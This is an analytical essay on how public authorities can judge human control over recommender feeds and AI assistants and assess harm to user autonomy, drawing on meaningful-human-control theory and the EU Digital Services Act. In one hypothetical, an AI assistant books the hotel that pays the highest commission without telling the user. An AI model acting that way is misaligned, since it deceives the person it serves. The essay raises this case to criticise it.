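# Human control over algorithms that shape individual choices: the information public authorities need and how they can judge effects on autonomy

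## How these systems influence choices, and what it means for people to control them

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a particular person sees. Video apps, social networks, online shops and news sites all use one because they hold far more material than anybody could look through. When someone opens a video app, the software picks the few dozen clips they will watch from among millions.

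People using a feed are free to scroll past what it recommends, search for something else or put the phone down. Even so, they mostly watch, read and buy from among the things it shows them, which differ from one person to the next, change within the hour and leave no public record. Governments have started to take an interest. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create and to open those systems to supervision. Officials with that kind of power need some idea of what it would mean for people to control a feed. This is hard to define because nobody approves the videos one by one, the engineers often can't explain why a particular clip came up, and users may have less say than anyone, even though they choose what to tap.

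### What happens between the catalogue and the screen

Most ranked feeds choose what to show in much the same way. Quick, crude filters first cut the whole catalogue down to hundreds or thousands of candidates, such as clips from accounts the person follows, clips popular in the same town, and clips that people with a similar history watched to the end. A statistical model then predicts how likely the person is to finish each clip, like it, send it to a friend or swipe it away. A formula combines these predictions into one score per clip, usually by giving each predicted action a weight and adding up the results. This score is the ranking objective, the quantity the makers built the system to maximize. The system then sorts the clips by score and generally makes some adjustments before showing them, such as limiting how many clips in a row come from the same creator, removing clips that break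 the platform's rules, and inserting adverts.

The system then records the response. Watch time, a like or a pause in scrolling each leave an engagement signal, a record of behaviour that the system counts as interest. These signals go back into the model and shape the next round of predictions. An explicit preference, which the user states through a setting, a button or a survey answer, can enter at the same point, but only if the designers gave it a place in the filters or the formula. The system collects responses only to what it has already shown, so a clip that never reaches the screen generates no watch time, and the data can't show that the person would have liked it better.

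If a hypothetical video app has 10 million users and shows each of them 100 recommended videos a day, it makes one billion recommendations a day.

Much the same thing happens outside video. *‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2017) describes how a search engine evaluates and ranks millions of pages, with paid listings in the most prominent places. Searchers could in theory go through all the results, but in practice they look at the first page or two. A shop's product ranking narrows a catalogue in the same way. So does online advertising, which takes into account what an advertiser will pay as well as the prediction of who will click.

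AI assistants are a less settled case. Someone who asks an assistant for a hotel gets perhaps three names, picked from thousands by a process the person can't see, with no second page listing the rest. An assistant can also learn from people's responses more slowly than a feed does, through its memory of earlier conversations or through ratings the developer uses to train a later version. Unlike most ranked lists, it can give reasons for choosing a hotel. But assistants still strongly resemble feeds and ranked lists in the ways that matter for judging influence, because they cut a large set of options down to a small one, order it by a criterion the operator chose, and use people's responses in later selections.

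### Nudges, and nudges that keep adjusting

People usually call this sort of influence a "nudge". Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose 2008 book made the word popular, use it for any feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or greatly changing people's economic incentives. Their standard example is a cafeteria that puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake. More people take fruit, though both are still available at the same price.

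Yeung argues that feeds, search results and product recommendations are also nudges, of a much stronger kind. She separates them from fully automated decisions, in which a machine makes the final decision, such as refusing a loan or issuing a ticket. With decision guidance, the software only arranges the options, and the individual still decides.

Yeung compares a speed hump with the navigation in Google Maps. Neither compels the driver. But the hump is fixed and the same for everyone, so it slows ambulances as well as speeding drivers, whereas the navigation tracks one particular car and works out a new route when the driver ignores a suggested turn. Yeung calls this second kind of influence a hypernudge, and she lists three directions in which the information flows. The system refines the choices it offers one person in response to that person's behaviour and surroundings. Data also flow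 back to the designer, who can store them and use them for something else. And the system adjusts the choices it offers each person in light of trends across the whole population. On the invented app, a user who lingers on one cookery clip soon gets more of them, the company learns something about that user's evenings that it might sell to advertisers, and a pattern found among the other 9,999,999 users changes what this one sees tomorrow.

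Personalisation makes these systems hard to inspect. Anyone can walk into a cafeteria and see or photograph where the cake is, but a user of a personalised app sees only their own version, and outsiders don't see it at all. Constant updating adds to the difficulty, because the system replaces arrangements that fail to influence a user, so an inspector's findings may soon be out of date. These systems can also affect far more people at once. Yeung points out that a speed hump affects a car or two at a time, while one change by Facebook can affect millions of people. In one experiment, Facebook altered the News Feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether the emotions in them would change what those users posted.

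Yeung calls these techniques extraordinarily powerful, but that is a theorist's judgement about a mechanism, and how much a given feed changes people's choices has to be measured case by case. She also says little about a difference that matters for control. The cafeteria manager wants people to eat fruit, whereas the designers of a feed rarely want anyone to watch a particular clip, or even know which clips the system will favour. They choose a ranking objective, which is where any intention lies, and the system finds the arrangement that serves it.

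A feed is a control system in the sense that Yeung borrows from the study of regulation, because it gathers information, has a target and moves people's behaviour towards that target. Whether people also control the feed is a separate question.

### An idea from the weapons debate

In 2013 Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, began circulating papers that called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks by autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. This machine autonomy is different from personal autonomy, the ability to form one's own aims and act on them, which feeds put in question. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, trace the campaign to two premises: that machines should not apply force without any human control,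 and that a person who presses a fire button when a computer gives the signal, without understanding the situation, does not exercise meaningful control.

Many states accepted the phrase more quickly than they had the idea of a ban. Abbink and colleagues think this was partly because it allowed some autonomous functions, and partly because people without technical training could understand it. It also meant that diplomats didn't have to define "autonomy".

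The phrase lacked a theory. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, starting from work on moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, summarise Fischer and Ravizza's view as holding that people are morally responsible for an act when it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask what conditions would have to hold for this to apply to acts carried out through a machine.

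Some scholars argue that being "in the loop" is not enough to give a person control. A person can influence part of a process but not the part that matters morally, or can lack the information and options needed to do anything useful. Even a person with real causal influence may be unable to respond properly, or may misunderstand what the machine can do. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so a rule that holds someone responsible who has none of these is unfair, and courts will struggle to enforce it.

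One account of human control replaces the requirement that a human be present with two necessary conditions. The first, *tracking*, is that the system should be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The second, *tracing*, is that it should always be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one human involved in the system's design or operation. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) tightens the second condition by requiring that this person have a proper moral and technical understanding, so a name on an organisation chart is not enough.

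They explain tracking by comparing it to a thermometer. The mercury tracks temperature but not humidity, because it moves with the temperature and stays put when only the humidity changes. Likewise, a person who accepts a new job whenever the salary is higher, and for no other reason, tracks money. This suggests a rough test of whether a system tracks a reason, by varying that reason, holding everything else constant and seeing whether the output changes.

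### The two conditions applied to a feed

Neither condition requires a person to approve each output. Some writers in the weapons debate do want an operator to make a decision close in time to every attack, while another holds that careful planning and targeting procedures beforehand can be enough. Approving each output is hardly practical for a feed. If reviewers on the invented app spent ten seconds on each of its billion daily recommendations, the company would need about 350,000 of them working eight hours a day, seven days a week, or roughly one reviewer for every 29 users. Abbink and colleagues point out more generally that the speed and volume of data in recommender systems can exceed any human capacity to monitor them. People exercise any control they have over a feed before the recommendation, when they choose the objective, the data and the limits, or afterwards, when they look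 at what happened.

A harder question about tracking is whose reasons the system should respond to. Suppose a user of the app pressed "not interested" on betting-tip videos last month but still stops to watch when one appears. The company earns more the longer he stays. The public has reasons too, since a town doesn't want its problem gamblers shown betting tips at midnight, and some of those reasons may have the force of law. If the ranking objective contains only predicted watch time, the feed will track what holds this man's attention, and with it the company's revenue, but his stated wish will have no effect. The thermometer test shows this because turning the "not interested" setting on and off, with his viewing history unchanged, doesn't change the list.

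It is not entirely clear whether Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition would condemn that feed. In their summary, a system should track the moral reasons of those who design and deploy it. This suits a weapon, which ought to follow a commander's lawful reasons, but applied literally to a commercial feed, it means the company's reasons. Wanting revenue is not obviously a moral reason, but a company can usually find a moral reason for giving people what they watch. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues refer more broadly to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and in their example of automated hiring they count the applicants' reasons as well as the employer's. This broader version suits feeds much better, but it includes reasons that conflict, and the theory has no rule for settling the conflict. They ask for an inclusive specification and careful communication,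 which is sensible advice about procedure but does not settle whose reasons should prevail.

A feed can respond faithfully to human reasons and still be bad or unjust. Authorities need to know which reasons the system responds to and who decided that the others would count for less.

A feed can fail the stricter version of the tracing condition, even though tracing looks easier because every feed has engineers. The betting clips, for example, might have got there in the following way. A product team gave more weight to whether people finish a clip. A trial showed that people spent more time on the app, so the team launched the change. Short clips rose, including betting clips, which people tend to finish. The data scientist understood the model but had never thought about gambling, while someone in the policy department knew a good deal about gambling but nothing about the change. Human decisions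 led to the outcome, but nobody involved had both the technical and the moral understanding that the stricter version requires.

### Four properties that designers could build in

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to turn the two conditions into something engineers could use. After a structured group exercise among engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers, they proposed four properties, which they illustrated with automated cars and automated hiring. These properties are reasoned proposals rather than findings about what keeps systems under control, but they apply well to a feed.

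The system should have an explicit *moral operational design domain*. Car makers use "operational design domain" for the conditions in which the automation is meant to work, such as certain roads and weather. Adding "moral" extends this to what the system ought to do, as well as what it can do. For the invented app, the domain might say that it recommends entertainment to adults, never recommends betting tips to anyone who has declined them, and sends nothing to children after ten at night. Without a document like this, nobody can say that the feed has gone out of bounds. According to the paper, the boundaries will probably stay blurred because people disagree about morals, so setting them calls for deliberate assessment rather than box-ticking. That assessment may conclude that a given setting should have no AI in it.

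Humans and machines should have *compatible representations* of the task and of each other. In hiring, the software may define "competence" differently from the applicant. A feed app records "interest" as finished clips and seconds of watching. Its user may like a cousin's post out of courtesy, and may not know that hesitating over a video of a car crash leads the app to show more of them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues doubt that software can infer what people want just by observing what they do, because human planning departs systematically from the rationality that such methods assume. Their doubt applies to any feed that learns from behaviour alone.

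The third property is that a person's *ability* to control a system should be at least as great as their *authority* over it, and their authority at least as great as their *responsibility* for it. A manager who has the last word on hiring but approves whatever the software suggests has authority without ability. Similar mismatches are common with feeds. An app's head of user safety may be responsible for harm but have no authority over the ranking objective, and a regulator may have the authority to order a change but lack the data to work out which one.

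Finally, the system's actions should have *explicit links to human decisions*. Anyone who makes a decision with moral weight should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and anyone looking at an outcome should be able to find the decisions behind it, so somebody has to log them. This asks for more than the original tracing condition did. It is also the hardest requirement to apply to a feed. Someone who traces a run of betting clips back to its source first reaches a model that adjusts itself continually and that no one wrote line by line. But people did decide what to predict, which signals to learn from, how much each should count, and when to launch. A company can log those decisions, and an authority can ask to see the log.

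### Objections

Critics of meaningful human control complain, with some justification, that the phrase means too many things. Liu and Xu report that it still has no universally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, says the term is meant to pick out the kind of control that prevents "responsibility gaps", situations where no moral agent is responsible, but finds an ambiguity running through the current accounts. For feeds, this vagueness causes practical problems. The "human" might be the engineer, the content moderator, the user or the minister, and the "control" might be over the training data, the objective, the finished list, or whether thirteen-year-olds get a personalised list at all. A company could truthfully show that its engineers have excellent control of the system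 while its users have almost none, and both sides of the argument could still use the term "meaningful human control".

Ben Green raises a more basic objection, which would apply even if the definition were perfect. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight. Green finds that all three approaches assume abilities that people mostly don't have.

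Most of the evidence, which comes from several fields, suggests that people are poor at correcting algorithms. They defer to automated advice, even after training and explicit instructions to check it. Police officers in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When people do depart from automated advice, they tend to do so in the wrong cases. American judges often overrode algorithmic recommendations to release defendants, and they were frequently harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score. Explanations of the algorithm's output did not make people better at using it, and in some experiments made them trust wrong answers more. In at least one exception, staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

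Green therefore also criticizes the policies themselves. If the overseer can't catch the errors, requiring an overseer makes a faulty system look safe and shifts the blame down to that person. After Detroit police arrested a man based on a plainly wrong facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, while the people who had chosen the system received little blame.

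Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, and his cases mostly involve judges, police officers and welfare staff. On a feed, only the user is in that position. It seems fair to extend his concerns about oversight to user controls, meaning the settings and buttons that let people change what the system shows them. A rule that relies on users to police their own feeds puts them in the position of a frontline operator, with nominal authority, poor information, a second or two per item, and the blame afterwards for what they watched. The analogy isn't perfect, because a judge has to guess whether a stranger will reoffend, while a user who asks for fewer betting clips is the best available authority on that wish. People may be poor at monitoring a recommender system and still be good at telling it what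 they want, provided that the system responds.

### Replies

Defenders of meaningful human control can reply that they never thought having a person operate or approve a system was enough to control it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven begin by rejecting that idea, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use a manager who signs whatever the software suggests as an example of what not to build. This answers the charge that they are naive, but it doesn't show that anyone can meet their stricter standard.

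*TechDispatch #2/2025*, published on 23 September 2025 by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, tries to explain how human oversight can be made effective. It accepts most of the critics' case against such oversight. According to an external audit, Spanish police followed a system that rates the risk of domestic violence in 95% of cases. Polish job-centre advisers could formally correct an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories, but they were hindered by too many clients, too little training and, in places, managers who discouraged or forbade corrections. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 academic study. Operators need a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, real freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. The organisation has to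 supply most of this through decent working conditions, enough time, training that includes examples of the system failing, and regular outside audits of both the overseers and the software.

The last condition is the difficult one for a commercial feed. The EDPS cites a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, which found that they were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones. They tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. If that holds for recruiters and loan officers, there is little reason to expect better of staff whose employer earns money from every extra minute of viewing, and giving them better dashboards would not solve the problem.

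For high-volume systems, the EDPS discusses sampling, where people review a selection of outputs after the event. The invented app illustrates the EDPS's reservations about this method. If reviewers examined 1,000 randomly chosen recommendations a day, they would see one in a million. Over a year, about 96 in every 100 users would never have a recommendation reviewed. The sample would give a decent picture of what the app shows people in general, but it would reveal little about problems affecting a small group. If something went badly wrong for 10,000 users, reviewers would see about one of their recommendations a day, with nothing to mark it as part of a pattern. The EDPS therefore advises choosing samples that cover different groups and looking harder where the risk is higher. Even then, sampling finds harm only after it has happened.

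The EDPS guidance concentrates on operators who supervise a system in real time, and it states that it does not offer a legal interpretation. The passage most relevant to feeds says that recommendations can steer a person who formally makes the final decision, and that an organisation should treat a system as if it ran on its own when operators rely heavily on its recommendations. That passage is about professionals using decision-support tools. Someone choosing what to watch at home relies on recommendations at least as heavily, but the EDPS does not extend its advice to viewers.

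The two sides are closer than they first appear. Green would keep human judgement, but he wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that any promised human oversight works, and then to win public approval. The EDPS reports a similar proposal, called "institutionalised distrust", which also begins with a written justification and adds limited terms for overseers and collective decisions. The two sides still disagree about how much better people become at overseeing algorithms under better conditions. Green calls that an open empirical question and is pessimistic. He concedes that some measures help, such as making people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's, but he doubts that any training can remove deference to the machine altogether.

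The dispute matters less for feeds than for courts, because no amount of training would provide a competent person to review each of a billion recommendations. Control has to rest with the people who set the system up and with institutions strong enough to question them. Green's remedy doesn't transfer directly, because he wrote about public agencies, which can reasonably be required to seek public approval before they adopt a tool. A private video app changes its ranking without asking anybody, and whether it should have to ask is a political choice.

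### What an authority has to be able to answer

Overseers can use tracking, tracing and the four properties to decide what to find out about a feed. They need to know what its goal is, whose reasons it responds to, who can change it, and how those changes affect people. These criteria are not enough to certify that the feed is under control.

A full description of what a recommendation system is designed to do includes its ranking objective in the form the software uses, such as a weighted sum of predictions about whether a user will finish, like and share an item. A general aim such as "helping people discover what they love" is too vague. The description should also cover the system's limits, including what the app must never recommend, to whom, and where those rules are written down.

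To judge whose reasons a system responds to, an authority would want to test how its output changes when people's input changes. It would want to see whether clicking "not interested" changes a user's feed, by how much and for how long, and what the system does when that click conflicts with the same user's watch time. It would also want to know how the system responds to the reasons of people who don't use the app, and who decided whose reasons take priority.

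To find out who can change the system, an authority needs to list the specific people involved and the power each actually has. On the invented app, the list might include a product team that can change the objective in an afternoon, a safety team that can only advise, and users who have a few buttons with uncertain effects. It should also include the authority itself. If the authority can order a change but can't tell whether the company made it, it has less control than its statute suggests.

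A company's documents are least useful for predicting how people will respond to a change in the system, because they describe the software. If the app stops counting watch time on betting clips in its ranking formula, users may watch fewer of them, find them through search, or move on to something worse. Reading the formula will not show which of these will happen. An A/B test can help answer this by making the change for one randomly chosen group of users but not for another, then comparing the two. Companies that run large feeds routinely do this for their own purposes, so their files may already contain part of the answer.

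## Deciding what counts as harm to autonomy

Suppose the company behind the invented app ran such a test on a new ranking formula, and the users who got it spent twelve minutes a day longer on the app (also an invented figure) than those who kept the old one. Because the company assigned people at random, it is reasonable to say that the formula caused the increase. It is much less clear that anyone lost any autonomy. The company will say that people liked the new feed better, a campaigner will say that the company found a better way of keeping them there, and the test result is consistent with both explanations.

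The two sides disagree about what a loss of autonomy is, so more data won't settle the dispute. An authority has to choose its standard before it collects evidence. Otherwise it will be tempted to pick whichever standard fits what it found, and the company will pick a different one. If the authority chooses early, investigators will also know what to ask for, since some standards call for interviews with users and others for the company's design documents.

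Most of the philosophy and law that bears on feeds uses one or more of four standards for autonomy. Depending on the standard, a person is autonomous if they have adequate options (the options standard), can reason about those options without manipulation (the manipulation standard), have aims that are their own on reflection (the reflection standard), or have the information they need to act on their values (the information standard).

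### Four standards

Philosophers including Marina Oshana, Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar think autonomy depends on a person's real opportunities, which society can open or close, as well as on what goes on in the person's head. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, agree that theories concerned only with individual self-control leave out these opportunities. For a feed, the options standard means checking whether the person could realistically have found other videos by searching, switched the personalisation off, or left without losing touch with their friends. These things are fairly easy to check, but a company can pass too easily, because an off switch buried in a menu is technically an option. The standard also doesn't detect deception, since someone with plenty of options may still have been tricked into choosing one.

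The manipulation standard is about how people choose. Its defenders include Fischer and Ravizza, whose account of responsibility underlies the tracking condition. On their view, people act autonomously when they grasp the reasons that matter and control their actions in light of them. Bonicalzi and colleagues add that this presumably takes some ability to monitor one's surroundings and weigh the likely benefits and drawbacks of different actions. Manipulation influences people by bypassing that process or exploiting its weaknesses. If the invented app held back a user's "likes" all day and released them in a burst whenever its model predicted that she was about to leave, she would probably stay without having any new reason to.

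Nobody weighs every cost and benefit, so the standard has to be ordinary human reasoning, including its shortcuts. It is also hard to say, without being arbitrary, which causes of a decision defeat autonomy and which are the normal causes behind everything people do. The philosopher Derk Pereboom has raised this objection to theories of this type.

Under the reflection standard, autonomy depends on the person's motives. Harry Frankfurt, its best-known defender, thinks people act autonomously when they act on desires that they want to be moved by. An addict who hates his craving and gives in to it fails this test. Gary Watson emphasises considered judgements and Michael Bratman long-term plans, but all three hold that autonomous people recognise their motives as their own. However, an addict who is content with his craving passes the test, and so may someone whom a skilled manipulator has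 led to endorse their own motives. Bonicalzi and colleagues take no side between Frankfurt's view and Fischer and Ravizza's, since each identifies something that ordinary self-government involves. They suggest a useful version of the reflection test, which is whether people acted on motives that they will regret endorsing, or would not have endorsed with enough time and mental energy to think.

The information standard comes from *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham. They distinguish practical agency, the ability to act effectively according to one's values, from cognitive agency, the ability to control one's own beliefs, desires and attitudes by evaluating them. People need information for both. In one of their examples, Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move into her flat after an accident in 2015 left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. The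 building manager screened him with CrimSAFE, a tool that reports whether it has found a disqualifying criminal record but not what the record is. It flagged one, and the manager turned him down, although Mikhail had no convictions. Since neither the manager nor Arroyo knew what he was supposed to have done, she had no specific allegation to contest.

Rubel and colleagues think Arroyo suffered two wrongs, the loss of a home for her son and the lack of any explanation. They point out that American law on background checks requires employers to notify people but does not say when, so a company can comply and still leave someone no time to correct a mistake. They argue that people have a claim to information that matters to their lives, but that other considerations can outweigh it.

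This is harder to apply to a feed, which makes thousands of tiny selections instead of one large decision that clearly disadvantages someone. Still, a man who sees betting tips every night could reasonably want to know that the app treats his pausing on a post as interest. Without knowing this, he can't change what he sees, which affects his practical agency. He may also draw the wrong conclusion about himself or about how many people bet, which affects his cognitive agency.

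Votta's master's thesis on the Digital Services Act, *Autonomy in the Age of Transparency* (2026), argues that disclosure can overburden users while leaving the design that steers them unchanged. This is a legal and philosophical argument, not a finding about users, but it is a good reason not to rely on the information standard alone.

An authority can use several standards at once, as long as it says how they combine. The safest rule is probably to count a serious failure on any one of them as harm to autonomy. Otherwise a company could excuse manipulation by pointing to a thorough privacy notice, or a useless "not interested" button by saying that people can delete the app.

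An authority also has to decide whether a failed attempt to undermine autonomy counts as harm. Bonicalzi and colleagues distinguish *descriptive autonomy*, the capacities a person actually exercises, from *normative autonomy*, the right to be treated as someone who can decide for themselves. A misleading advert that experienced users see through violates their normative autonomy but leaves their descriptive autonomy intact. If an authority requires proof that people lost control of their choices, it can't act against a company until its tricks work. If it punishes attempts, it can act sooner, but it needs good evidence about the design and perhaps about the designers' intentions.

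### Persuasion, changes of taste and damage to health

Companies routinely persuade people, and there is usually nothing wrong with that. The psychologist B. J. Fogg, who began studying computers as persuasive technologies in the 1990s, defined persuasion as an attempt to shape, reinforce or change behaviour, feelings or thoughts, generally without deception or coercion. Bonicalzi and colleagues distinguish it from three other things a computer can do: manipulate, by tricking someone into a belief or action; deceive, by misrepresenting the facts; and constrain, by openly making the alternatives more burdensome. A clip that argues for a football bet by going through the team's injuries is persuasion. A clip with made-up winnings is deception, and an app that won't play the next video until the user has watched a betting advert is a mild form of constraint.

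The line between persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw. A rough test is whether the influence would still work if the user knew exactly what the company was doing and why. News of a player's injury would still be a reason to bet or not to bet, but a burst of likes that an app had held back to deliver together would lose much of its appeal. If disclosure destroys the effect, that is a strong sign of manipulation. An influence that survives disclosure may still be manipulative, because some influences exploit a weakness that knowledge doesn't remove, as with people who know how slot machines work and play them anyway.

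People's tastes also change without any loss of autonomy, as when friends, teachers or radio stations influence what they like. Bonicalzi and colleagues say that a recommender may lead users to consider options they would never have thought of, or to give up ones they would have considered, without threatening their autonomy. *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems* (Varshney, 2020) describes an experiment which found that people write shorter, more predictable and less colourful messages when their phones suggest the next word. Nobody tricked them, and they could have ignored every suggestion. The change may be a pity, but it is hard to call it a loss of autonomy unless the writers mind it and can't do anything about it.

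Varshney takes a stricter view, based on medical ethics, where autonomy requires liberty, meaning independence from controlling influences, and agency, the capacity for intentional action. He says that recommender systems evidently deprive users of liberty, and often of agency too, because users rarely give informed consent. If that were so, every recommender would harm autonomy, and an authority could not use this standard to tell a bad one from a tolerable one. The two conditions are sensible, but whether a feed is controlling has to be shown in each case.

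Harm to health is separate from harm to autonomy. In February 2026 the European Commission published preliminary findings on the design of TikTok. *TikTok under the DSA* (University of Luxembourg, 2026), a commentary on those findings, lists more exposure to harmful content, effects on minors' mental well-being, and distorted autonomy as separate possible effects of design choices. A woman who knows that late-night videos keep her from sleeping enough, has controls that work, and watches anyway is freely harming her health. A feed that tricked a man into taking up jogging would be manipulative even though the jogging would do him good. An authority with power to act on harm to health should use that power and prove that harm, which is likely to be easier than showing that people did not freely make their unhealthy choices.

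### Four hard cases

#### The hobby that someone comes to love

A user of the invented app pauses on a clip about bookbinding, which she has never thought about. The feed shows her another, then a dozen, and a year later she has a workbench and a small circle of friends who bind books. The feed plainly changed her preferences. By the reflection standard, this did not harm her autonomy, because she is glad to have the motive. On a view like Frankfurt's, it doesn't matter where the motive came from.

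Her gratitude is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because the process that gave her the hobby also led her to approve of it. An authority therefore has reason to check how the feed got her there. If it showed her things she lingered on and could have skipped, no standard gives much ground for complaint. But suppose a tool manufacturer paid the company to bring in new bookbinders, and the company never told her. She might love the hobby just as much, but she would have lacked information she could reasonably want when deciding how far to trust the feed and what to buy. An authority could object to the concealment without claiming that her hobby isn't really hers.

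#### The person who says he wants to stop

The man who declined betting tips has also set the app to remind him to stop at eleven. Most nights he dismisses the reminder and watches until one. He has adequate options in one sense, since he could put the phone down, and nobody has lied to him. But his behaviour conflicts with his stated wish, and the reflection standard deals with this kind of conflict.

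A man who keeps watching a video feed past the limit he set may not be doing what he wants, although the company will say that his behaviour shows he is. Bonicalzi and colleagues say that a recommender may fail to distinguish people's real interests from a tendency to indulge addictively in more content, which can leave them feeling regret or anger. But people broke their resolutions long before feeds existed, and someone who stays up too late with a detective novel has not lost his autonomy to the publisher. The company has a record of the man's limit, so it can't plausibly claim that it didn't know about it. An authority would have a case against the company if it had evidence that the feed makes his own wish harder to carry out, for example because the formula ignores the limit or because the most gripping clips arrive just after the reminder.

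#### The user who hands over the choice

A traveller tells an AI assistant to book any decent hotel near the station for under a hundred euros. She never sees the alternatives and doesn't want to. Delegating the choice is itself an autonomous decision, and often a sensible one when there are thousands of hotels. So software making the choice can't by itself be a harm to her autonomy.

Whether the assistant harms the traveller's autonomy depends on what she agreed to. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026), a paper on competition law, compares a platform's recommendations with an "independent-advice benchmark" and lists fifteen other objectives that may lead a platform to depart from it, including commercial, strategic and data-gathering ones. The traveller presumably thinks the assistant is advising her. If it picks the hotel that pays the highest commission without telling her,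 her consent doesn't cover that. If it told her about the commission and she said "fine, just book it", her consent covers it.

Many users never deliberately hand over the choice. They press "accept" because the service offers nothing else, and Varshney is right to doubt that this amounts to informed consent. The delegation should also be easy to take back, because a setting that someone chose three years ago is poor evidence of what they want now.

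#### The honest advert at a bad moment

A woman who has just separated from her husband sees an advert for an expensive cosmetic treatment at two in the morning. Every claim in the advert is true. The company's model selected it because people who behave as she has tonight are more likely to click.

Votta discusses a similar case, adverts that exploit young women's insecurities, and argues that the resulting purchases lack authentic autonomy. The counter-argument is that advertising is useful mostly because it is well timed. Someone with a leaking roof wants to see adverts for roofers, and a crisis line would want to reach this woman at two in the morning.

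The difference seems to lie in how the timing affects the customer's judgement. A roofer's advert arrives when the need is greatest, and the customer can judge it about as well as at any other time. The cosmetic advert may work because she is temporarily less able to judge it. The timing was merely convenient if most people in her position would buy the same treatment from the same advert a week later, but it exploited a weakness if most would decline. In that case it breaches the manipulation standard even though the advert is honest. The company may never have decided to target distress, and the model may simply have found the pattern. An authority that requires proof of intention could not act then, which is an argument for a standard that also considers effects.

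### Objections to protecting autonomy at all

One objection is that the influence of feeds can't be singled out as a harm, because all influence changes preferences. There is no neutral feed to compare with, since even a list in date order favours people who post often. *Harmful Online Choice Architecture* (2024), by the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, accepts that any interface offering choices has to present them in some way, and that much of this design helps users. It calls the design harmful when it worsens users' decisions.

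The best reply is that autonomy never meant freedom from influence. Bonicalzi and colleagues make this point and suggest concentrating on cases where a recommender overrides people's evolving needs instead of serving them, and does so by questionable means such as manipulation or deception. But this also means an authority can't restore the preferences people would have had without any influence, because no such preferences exist. It can only compare designs and judge which leaves people more able to run their own lives.

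The charge of paternalism is more serious. If officials protect people's "true" preferences against the ones people act on, the officials seem to be deciding what those people really want. A user who watches four hours a day and says he enjoys it is entitled to tell a regulator not to interfere. Theories that tie autonomy to a person's true interests are especially open to this objection, because someone else may claim to know those interests better than the person does.

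The objection that regulation is paternalistic has less force against a narrower policy. The man with the betting clips told the app what he wanted, and a regulator who makes the button work is making the company respect his choice. Applying the manipulation and information standards requires a view about how the company treated people, not about what they ought to want. Giving users a control that works is also much less paternalistic than taking videos away. But if adults like what they watch, have working controls and know how the feed selects it, an authority that still objects should admit that it is protecting their health or the public, and justify that separately. Children are different, since most people accept some paternalism towards them.

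Some critics say instead that autonomy is too vague to enforce. BVDW (2025), a German digital industry association, complains that "dark patterns", interface designs that steer people into decisions against their wishes, have no uniform definition. It wants a clearer line between unfair manipulation and permissible design. The association has an interest in saying this because its members would bear the cost of enforcement, but it is right that firms can't comply with a standard they can't predict.

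Vagueness is a common problem in law, and courts and regulators reduce it over time. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also rests on a broad idea, unfairness, but definitions, a blacklist and more than seventy judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have clarified it. Psychologists have had some success too, with a questionnaire called the Index of Autonomous Functioning that measures, among other things, how susceptible people are to control. It was built to measure a trait of individuals, and Varshney proposes adapting it to recommender systems but reports no trial. For now, the more promising remedy is for authorities to publish their criteria and worked examples, including examples of what they will leave alone.

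### What the law asks

Under Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, online platforms may not use the design or running of their interfaces to trick or manipulate people. The ban also covers anything else in an interface that "materially distorts or impairs" a person's capacity to choose freely and with the facts they need. This combines the manipulation and information standards. The word "materially" excludes trivial cases. Recital 67, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to distortion "either on purpose or in effect", which suggests that an authority need not prove intention. The recital also refers to "autonomous" choices, but recitals help to interpret the law and do not impose obligations, so an authority relying purely on the reflection standard should expect a challenge.

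The article does not define manipulation or specify whether the test is the effect on an average user or on a vulnerable one. The choice between them would probably decide the case of the advert at two in the morning. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive normally considers the effect on the average consumer, or on the average member of a group that a trader targets, and gives extra protection to people who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity.

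Article 25 also does not apply to practices that fall under that directive or the EU's data protection regulation, so an authority has to work out which law it is using before it chooses a test. Under the directive's general clause, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort the average consumer's economic behaviour, so that they make a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made. Applying that test means comparing what people do under the practice with what they would do without it, and a company's A/B tests might provide that comparison.

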